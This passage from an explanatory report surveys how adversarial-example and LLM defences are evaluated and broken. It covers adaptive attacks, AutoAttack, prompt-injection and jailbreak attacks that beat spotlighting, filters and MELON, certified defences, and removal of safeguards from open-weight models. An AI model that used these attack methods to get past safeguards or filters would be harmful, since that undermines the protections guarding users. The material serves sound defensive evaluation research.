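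The two defences that withstood the attacks were forms of adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective, since a model trained with PGD alone kept about half of its accuracy at the same perturbation budget. The attack used to train the model with thermometer encoding had relied on the same useless gradients, so that model never learned to resist a strong attack. The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack that averaged over more random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

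Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always win.
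- Random changes fool the model on images where the gradient attack failed.
- A much larger budget barely increases the success rate.

Any of these five signs is good evidence of a faulty test, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticised treating a defence as sound because it shows none of them. Defences that inject random noise into the network can appear robust because of obfuscated gradients, and the signs don't catch every case.

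### When the adaptive test is too weak

By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences from this better-tested generation, without needing new attack techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or used an objective with so many terms that gradient steps couldn't optimise it.

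One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, obfuscated gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest activations, for example the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. Changing the image by less than 0.1% can alter which activations survive and make the loss jump, so the slope of the loss at any point describes only a tiny region around it. The inventors reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined this with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

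Roth and colleagues' statistical detector, like Yu and colleagues' noise test, rejects an image if added noise shifts the classifier's scores too much. This catches attacks that stop just past a decision boundary, and also PGD, which drives the classifier's confidence abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the target image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

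A third case was a classifier that drew random numbers for each answer. The researchers found that it mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker needed no adversarial example and could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and authors have little incentive to do it well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a fixed test that leaves the author nothing to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

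1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps, halves them when too few are raising the loss, and resumes from the best image so far.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

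The second attack corrects a weakness in the usual loss, cross-entropy. Its slope is a sum of terms, none of which has a factor larger than 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose a model's three highest scores are 10, 7 and 4, with the correct label first. Then 1 − p is about 0.05. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but 1 − p drops to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein's loss divides one difference between scores by another:

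DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the correct label's score. The example gives −3/6 = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is also −0.5.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, not counting randomised ones, with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Mądry and colleagues' model lost only 3 points, ending at 44.0%, and several defences reported to be more robust than it turned out to be less so. Using several attacks mattered, because on one network the first attack left 89.5% accuracy and the second left 0%.

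Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It isn't tailored to the defence being tested, and an attack that is can be much stronger. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, while Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to 0.16% with an attack designed for that defence, though the two attacks may have been run on different networks.

Randomised defences are also hard to test. AutoAttack has a separate version for them, which averages over repeated runs, but users can easily pick the wrong one. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that the standard version failed against a simple randomised ensemble and printed only an easily missed warning. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (2020) excludes randomised models, models whose gradients are generally zero, and models that run an optimisation loop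 for each input, because no standard test is reliable for any of them. A high score on the leaderboard is therefore fairly good evidence of robustness, but a high AutoAttack score is very weak evidence for a defence of an excluded type.

Even a familiar attack can perform badly if it is poorly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same number of passes through the model and keeps the most damaging image found. Many attack libraries instead return the last image, even if an earlier one was more damaging.

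### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Research on language models repeated much of this history. Most papers tested defences on fixed lists of known jailbreaks, or ran a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

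They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attack, GCG, which they used on only one defence because gradient methods remain unreliable on text.
- A language model trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes an attack, sees the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Its weights are updated to favour what worked.
- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per target.
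- People. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to beat it, so the success rates don't rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand because an attack could score highly without defeating the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score just by repeating a phrase many times.

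**Prompting defences** add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A typical successful injection presented the malicious task as a step that the user's task required, so repeating the user's request didn't help. RPO, an instruction optimised to block jailbreaks, failed against 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of the gradient attacks.

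Defences that train the model did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat circuit breakers on 100% of harmful requests and StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating a system message. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with a reported 2% for fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on fixed attacks also failed.

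**Filtering defences** put a detector around the model. The search attack, which could see the detector's confidence, succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real notices.

The last two defences depend on a secret. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden dummy task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run and 95% when the attacker knew the design. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input. The attacker evaded this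 check and made the main model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Results for the AgentDojo tasks show how much depends on the underlying model. All columns refer to Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed | Tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
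| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who had run only the fixed attack would have concluded the model was safe. The "above 90%" headline figure does not hold for this model. Some defences appear to have helped, and Spotlighting, which was useless on Gemini, cut the success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues think a larger attack budget would close the gap, but they didn't test this. PIGuard gave the best protection on Gemini but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

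Human attackers were the most successful. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the program, with 75%, and two did worse.

The study left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack is bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but without testing them the study doesn't show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

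### Does unlimited effort overstate the risk?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Few real attackers would train a model by reinforcement learning or recruit 500 people to break one chatbot, so a defence that fails against such attacks might still stop almost everyone else. But security researchers normally assume a well-resourced attacker, so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the tester's effort. A defence may legitimately rely on attacks needing an impractical amount of computation, as encryption does, but Nasr and colleagues don't count one that a cluster of graphics processors could overcome in a day.

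Their own figures also weaken the objection, because the attacks often needed little effort. The median successful search against Gemini took between 13 and 46 queries. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on web-browsing agents also needed little feedback. They found that pages built to fool one agent could fool others without further queries, so limiting queries to the final target would not have stopped these attacks.

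Still, the reply doesn't settle how useful a defence is in practice. The search attack used each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide, and the tests didn't include account bans. MELON seems to have made attacks much harder for people. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of contest submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That comparison is rough, since different people tried different challenges. The success rate on several models even went up with PromptGuard, though a filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

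It makes sense for a developer to ask how many queries, hours and blocked accounts a successful attack takes, as well as how often a determined attacker succeeds. A defence that raises the number of queries from 13 to 20 achieves little, but one that raises it to 200,000 may be worth having even though someone will eventually break it.

### AI agents as testers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents that can read a paper and write code might make automation possible. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for an image defence and asked them to write a program that produces adversarial examples against it. Success is easy to verify by running the defended model on those examples.

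The benchmark has 51 defence implementations taken from research projects and 24 from a self-study course, whose exercises are published defences rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. A different agent did best on the research implementations, breaking 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Untidy research code was a large obstacle for the agents, as it was for the researchers, who failed to run most of the projects they tried. Adding a published attack on the same defence to the agent's context barely helped.

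These scores are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what an agent can break now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper argues that automated testing of this kind should be the minimum for any new defence. Defenders can also have an agent attack a defence before they publish it, though a failed attack gives only an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

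### How to read a defence paper

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a long checklist and a warning not to follow it blindly, because some useless defences would pass every item and some of the strongest known defences would fail at least one. The checklist is mainly useful for finding the flaws that have ruined earlier tests.

Take an invented paper about a CIFAR-10 classifier that adds random noise to each image, cleans the image with a second network and then labels it. The paper claims 81% robust accuracy at 8/255 against attackers with white-box access, and reports:

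| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92% |
| Single step, 8/255 | 74% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 81% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 32/255 | 79% |
| Images made on another model, 8/255 | 69% |

A reader could ask:

1. **What may the attacker know and change?** The paper states a budget and a level of access, so other researchers can test the claim. For a language model, the reader should look for the number of attempts allowed and the feedback the attacker receives.
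2. **How does the result compare with the record?** The best adversarially trained classifier has 75.28% under AutoAttack. Beating it by almost 6 points with a cleaning step would be a major advance and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
3. **Did the attack target the whole defence?** PGD should compute slopes through the cleaning network and average them over the noise. If it attacked only the classifier, the 81% applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.
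4. **Do stronger attacks do more damage?** Here they do less. One step beats twenty, images from another model beat white-box PGD, and quadrupling the budget costs only 2 points. These are three of the five signs of obfuscated gradients.
5. **Did the attack run for long enough?** The authors should double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and also try an attack that uses no gradients. For a language model, they should add people who know the design and try to break it.
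6. **Did the authors combine the attacks image by image?** Relative to 92%, the three attacks at 8/255 fooled the classifier on 18%, 11% and 23% of the images. If they all fooled it on different images, only 40% would survive. If the first two worked only on images that the third also fooled, 69% would. The paper's own data therefore put robust accuracy at no more than 69%, and possibly as low as 40%.
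7. **What does the defence cost?** The best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on unaltered images, 7.5 points more than this one, and the cleaning network takes extra time. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of tasks it still completes.
8. **Can other people check it?** They need the code and the exact weights that the authors tested.

The fourth answer is enough to reject the 81% figure. Even the 69% figure deserves little confidence until someone has attacked the noise, the cleaning network and the classifier together.

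## Defences that come with a proof

Attacks can give only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. A certified defence instead computes a certificate for each input, a distance within which no change can alter the system's answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker can read the weights and has unlimited computing power, as long as the change stays within that distance and the defender runs the system.

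Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate covering the whole perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Correctness has to be checked against the test set's labels, because a certificate proves only that the model's answer is stable. A model that is confidently wrong about an image can get a certificate for its wrong answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

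### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier, however large. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change the winner:

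R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. No change with an L2 length below R can alter the winning label. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

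The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker's change moves the whole cloud. The defender knows only that the classifier gives the winning label to 99% of the original cloud, so Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier with that property would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. It is one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, this boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A change of length 0.3 moves the cloud 1.2 standard deviations closer, and the winning label still gets 87% of the votes. The vote is tied only when the change reaches length 0.58. Every other classifier with the same 99% does at least as well, so the defender doesn't need to know how the network works inside.

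This certificate does not cover the usual max-norm budget. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, three times the certified radius of 0.58. If every value changes by the same amount, that radius covers only about 2.7/255 per value. Certifying 1.74 at this noise level would require the classifier to give a different label to no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. More noise gives larger radii but also obscures the image.

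### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on the label's true probability, using a method that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

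If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 98.9% and the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.57. Even if all the copies agree, the radius is only about 3.8 times the noise level, because 100,000 samples can't rule out rare disagreements.

On 2019 hardware, computing a certified radius took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can use a change just inside the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, but that change can't make the wrong label win.

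Some faster methods weaken the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the result of the vote in one pass and corrects its predictions using a calibration set. Such corrections normally assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set, but an attacker's inputs may not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, but it calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. Unless the calculation also bounds the approximation error, the result is an estimate rather than a proof.

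### Removing the noise first

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. The proof still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together form a single classifier.

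This raised certified accuracy at the same radius to 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method, without any new training. A diffusion model takes hundreds of steps to generate a picture from scratch, but a single step worked better here. Carlini and colleagues think that further steps destroy information about the original image. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a fine-tuned classifier. It lost its advantage at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, while an older method certified 23.4%.

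A single noise level for all images works well for either small or large certified radii, but not both. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. The classifier's certificate holds only where the chosen noise level stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

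The system certified 60.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, well above an earlier method that also varies the noise. But in the same tests, Carlini and colleagues' method, with a fixed noise level of 0.5, certified 64.4% and 52.4%. Choosing the noise for each image therefore helps mainly when one system must handle a wide range of radii. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to include every change allowed by the usual max-norm budget.

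### Following the budget through the network

Bound propagation deals with max-norm budgets directly. Instead of a single image, it feeds the network a range for every pixel value and works out the range of every number the network could compute. In interval bound propagation, the simplest version, each layer's output is a box with a centre and a half-width:

centre = W · x + b
half-width = |W| · ε

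W is the layer's weight matrix, |W| is the same matrix with its minus signs removed, and b is a list of constants. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out this rule for a first layer. Later layers use the previous box's half-widths in place of ε. If the correct label's score is higher than every other label's score throughout the final box, no change within the budget can make the model choose a wrong label.

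The boxes are usually too large. Suppose a small network has two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4. One hidden unit adds the inputs, and another subtracts the second input from the first. Both units replace negative results with zero. The final score is the first unit's output minus the second unit's output, and a positive score means "cat".

| Budget | Sum | Difference | Score according to the boxes | Lowest score really possible |
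|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.5 | 0.3 |

At the larger budget the network is still robust, but the method can't prove it because it combines the smallest sum with the largest difference, and no single input produces both. This error tends to grow with every layer. Exact verification avoids it by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

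### Training for the proof

Developers therefore train networks to make the boxes small. Certified training lowers the loss at the worst corner of the final box, which is never less than the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD training may underestimate that loss. The perturbation budget has to grow slowly during training. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 run in which the budget rises from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 epochs.

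Training on box bounds alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so recent methods mix the two losses. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start with a PGD-trained teacher network. They then train a second network of the same design to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while keeping its own boxes small. Surprisingly, loose interval bounds work better in training than tighter ones. Earlier work they cite attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss harder to minimise.

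Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much of the difficulty lies in the proof:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Certified student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher may well be robust on many images, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time. The verifier proved the student robust on 35.8% of images, and attacks failed on 36.7%, so the student's true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Its clean accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's.

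Progress at this budget has been slow. Well-tuned training on interval bounds alone certifies 35.3%, only half a percentage point less than the new method. SortNet, an earlier network with a specialised architecture, has the highest figure in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.4%.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another approach is to design the network so that its scores can't change quickly. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a network with a known constant L and an L2 budget, the certified radius is:

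R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2)

If the Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the certified radius is 0.6/1.41, or about 0.42. Computing the certificate takes only one pass through the network, with no risk of sampling error. Ordinary networks have Lipschitz constants too large for the certificate to be useful. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard network's lead of 10.2 disappeared within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

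Developers can multiply the layers' constants to bound L for the whole network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) kept each layer's constant at 1 by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. This let them train networks with up to two billion weights. On CIFAR-10, with generated images added to the training data, their best network had 92.7% clean accuracy, and they certified 68.6% of images at a radius of 0.28. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 they certified 22.4%, well below the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues reached with thousands of noisy copies per image.

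### Certified scores beside uncertified ones

The table compares the highest certified accuracies above with models that only attacks have tested, at the same budgets on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Uncertified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm 2/255 | 65.1%, Melis and colleagues | 72.4%, their PGD-trained teacher |
| Max-norm 8/255 | 40.4%, SortNet | 75.3%, the RobustBench leader |
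| L2 0.5 | 65.5%, Carlini and colleagues | 76.4%, average of 20 RobustBench models |

The proof accounts for only part of the 35-point gap in the middle row. The leader is a much larger network trained on generated images, whereas Melis and colleagues' teacher, which has the same small architecture as their certified student, scores only 42.0%. Extra images help certified networks too. Hu and colleagues added them while keeping the same 256-million-weight network, and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

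Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has been fairly stable since AutoAttack became standard, although better attacks could still lower the figures for uncertified models. A developer who chooses a certified classifier at 8/255 today therefore gives up a lot of likely robustness to get a proof.

### What the proof leaves out

Like adversarial training, a certificate gives no guarantee against changes outside its budget, such as a sticker, a rotation or a slightly larger adjustment to every pixel.

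The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and correct code, but computers round numbers and code can have bugs. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one Lipschitz certifier found errors that attackers could exploit. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits, even though attacks succeeded within the supposedly safe distance. Some methods also underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which makes the certified radius too large.

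Finally, the guarantee applies to the complete system, which for smoothing includes the noise and the vote. If the weights leak, the certificates for the defender's copy remain valid, but someone who runs a private copy can skip the vote or retrain the network. A proof of tamper resistance must assume a limit on changes to the weights rather than to the input.

### Certificates for language models

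There is no natural measure of distance between prompts, so certifying a language model requires choosing one. The Lipschitz approach has a further problem because standard attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. They do describe text-classifier certificates that measure distance by counting edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a character.

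Most attempts to protect chatbots use smoothing. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the replies. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that an attack suffix stops working if at least k of its characters change. If the changes have an 80% chance of breaking the attack in each of ten copies, at least half of the copies will be safe 99.4% of the time. If the attacker finds a suffix that the changes break only 30% of the time, this falls to 15%.

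The certificate therefore depends on how fragile the attack is, which the attacker controls. It assumes a strict cut-off, a number of changed characters beyond which the attack fails. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rates of GCG and PAIR decline gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the cut-off with a probability estimated from known attacks. The estimate describes those attacks better, but a new attack may be less fragile.

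Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, do not make this assumption about the attack. They delete random tokens from the user's part of the prompt, take a vote over many shortened versions, and certify the result against a limited number of changed tokens.

A simplified calculation shows how few changed tokens the certificate can cover. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each version keeps 20 of them, and an attacker has changed three. About 51% of the versions contain none of the changed tokens, so the attacker can influence at most 49% of the vote. The certificate then holds only if the winning answer originally had more than 99% of the vote. With four changed tokens, the attacker can influence about 60%, and even a unanimous vote can't be certified. Keeping only five tokens per version raises the limit to twelve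 changes, but leaves the model very little to read. Cheng and colleagues train their model to cope with such fragments.

One method reportedly cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on a Llama 3 model from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% comes from testing particular attacks, so it isn't a certified rate. A certificate that covers changes to about a dozen tokens doesn't cover a jailbreak that wraps a request in a page-long story, because the story changes far more tokens than that.

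## Why defence is hard once the attacker holds the weights

An attacker usually gains weight control, a private copy of the model to run and change, because the developer published the weights. Theft is also possible, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. They concluded that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones. The argument for this has five steps:

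1. The attacker can search for a working attack on their own computer, with exact gradients and without logs or bans.
2. Attacks found on a private copy can transfer to models that the attacker doesn't hold.
3. Detectors and filters are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out.
4. Adversarial training limits how a model responds to altered inputs, but not what further training does to its weights.
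5. Removing a safeguard costs far less than building the ability it guards.

### Whose copy the attacker wants to affect

The same defence can hold up when the attacker has to fool someone else's copy of the model and be worthless when the attacker's own copy will do:

| Defence | Someone else runs the model | The attacker runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Still helps within its budget, though the attacker has exact gradients | Further training can undo it |
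| Detector or filter | Still runs, though the attacker may be able to practise against a copy | The attacker leaves it out |
| Certificate | Still holds within its budget | The attacker can skip the vote or change the weights |
| Logs, bans and updates | Cover only what the attacker sends to the real system | Don't apply |

When someone else runs a certified classifier, its guarantees hold even if an attacker has a copy of the weights, because the proof already allows for an attacker who can read them. The copy does help the attacker with images that have no certificate. Even with Carlini and colleagues' method, these are about a third of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5.

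### Unlimited tries in private

If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten tries succeed about 1% of the time, 1,000 tries about 63% and 3,000 tries about 95%. A company that closes an account after ten suspicious requests keeps the attacker's chance near 1% per account, but it can't count or limit tries on an attacker's private copy of the model.

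Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. The 1 in 1,000 might be an average over 1,000 different requests, one of which the model always answers and 999 of which it never does. Repeating one of the 999 would then gain the attacker nothing. But attackers learn from their failures, and they can use gradients to work out what to change next. Schwinn's improved attack on circuit breakers, which needs the weights, succeeded on every request.

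An attacker with a private copy can also do things that a provider can forbid, such as prefilling the start of the model's answer. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on the original Llama 3 model, prefilling worked far more often than GCG. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that attackers will probably try low-effort methods like this before fine-tuning.

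An attack that works on a private copy also keeps working. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. By contrast, when researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic retrained the filter for everyone.

### From open models to closed ones

Attackers don't need the target's weights if they have those of a similar model. Jia and colleagues used five public models, three of them versions of CLIP, to make adversarial images. They altered each picture so that the public models represented it much like a second, unrelated picture, then asked commercial models to describe it. With a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8.

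Cleaning the images before the model processed them helped only somewhat. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence and 68.8% on average across six cleaning methods, which included JPEG compression and median filtering. The best of the six, a learned purifier, reduced the success rate to 58.7%.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the target model's description of the altered picture was to its description of the intended one, and counted 0.5 or more as a success. By this standard, the earlier attack M-Attack-v2 succeeded 38.3% of the time on GPT-5.4. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 5.5% for the same attack and model with a threshold of 0.8, and 11% to 24% on recent Gemini and Claude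 models. The two tests may have used images built on different public models, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Still, it seems much easier to make a commercial model's description roughly match the attacker's intended picture than to make it match exactly.

Attackers gain a lot from using a second open model, but less from adding more. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), images built on either of two open models alone fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time. Images built on both fooled it 41% of the time, and adding two more models raised this only to 45%. A preliminary test in the same paper suggests that attacks transfer better between models that share parts. The attack succeeded 82% of the time against a CLIP image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers, but only 39% to 52% of the time against three other encoders.

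Text attacks transfer less well. The attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded on 46.67% of requests to GPT-4.1 but only 18.67% to GPT-5. Most earlier attacks never succeeded on GPT-5. The paper attributes the low rates on closed models mainly to a separate filter that checks the finished answer. Better safety training could also contribute.

### Filters that the attacker can leave out

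Someone who has the weights can run the model without an external filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. This includes probes, because a probe reads the model's activations but has its own separate weights, and the model writes the same answer whether or not anyone computes the probe's score.

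Government testers already run models without their system-level safeguards, and anyone who stole the weights could do the same. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with closed American models. They switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the most the models could do.

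Tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations to remove its safeguards, matters only where those safeguards work. In these tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits, so an attacker who wanted it to do so had little to remove.

Casper and colleagues think publishing a filter alongside an open-weight model can still be very valuable. A company that builds a chatbot on the model can use the filter to guard against misuse by its customers, who don't control the company's copy of the model.

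### Why training against altered inputs doesn't protect the weights

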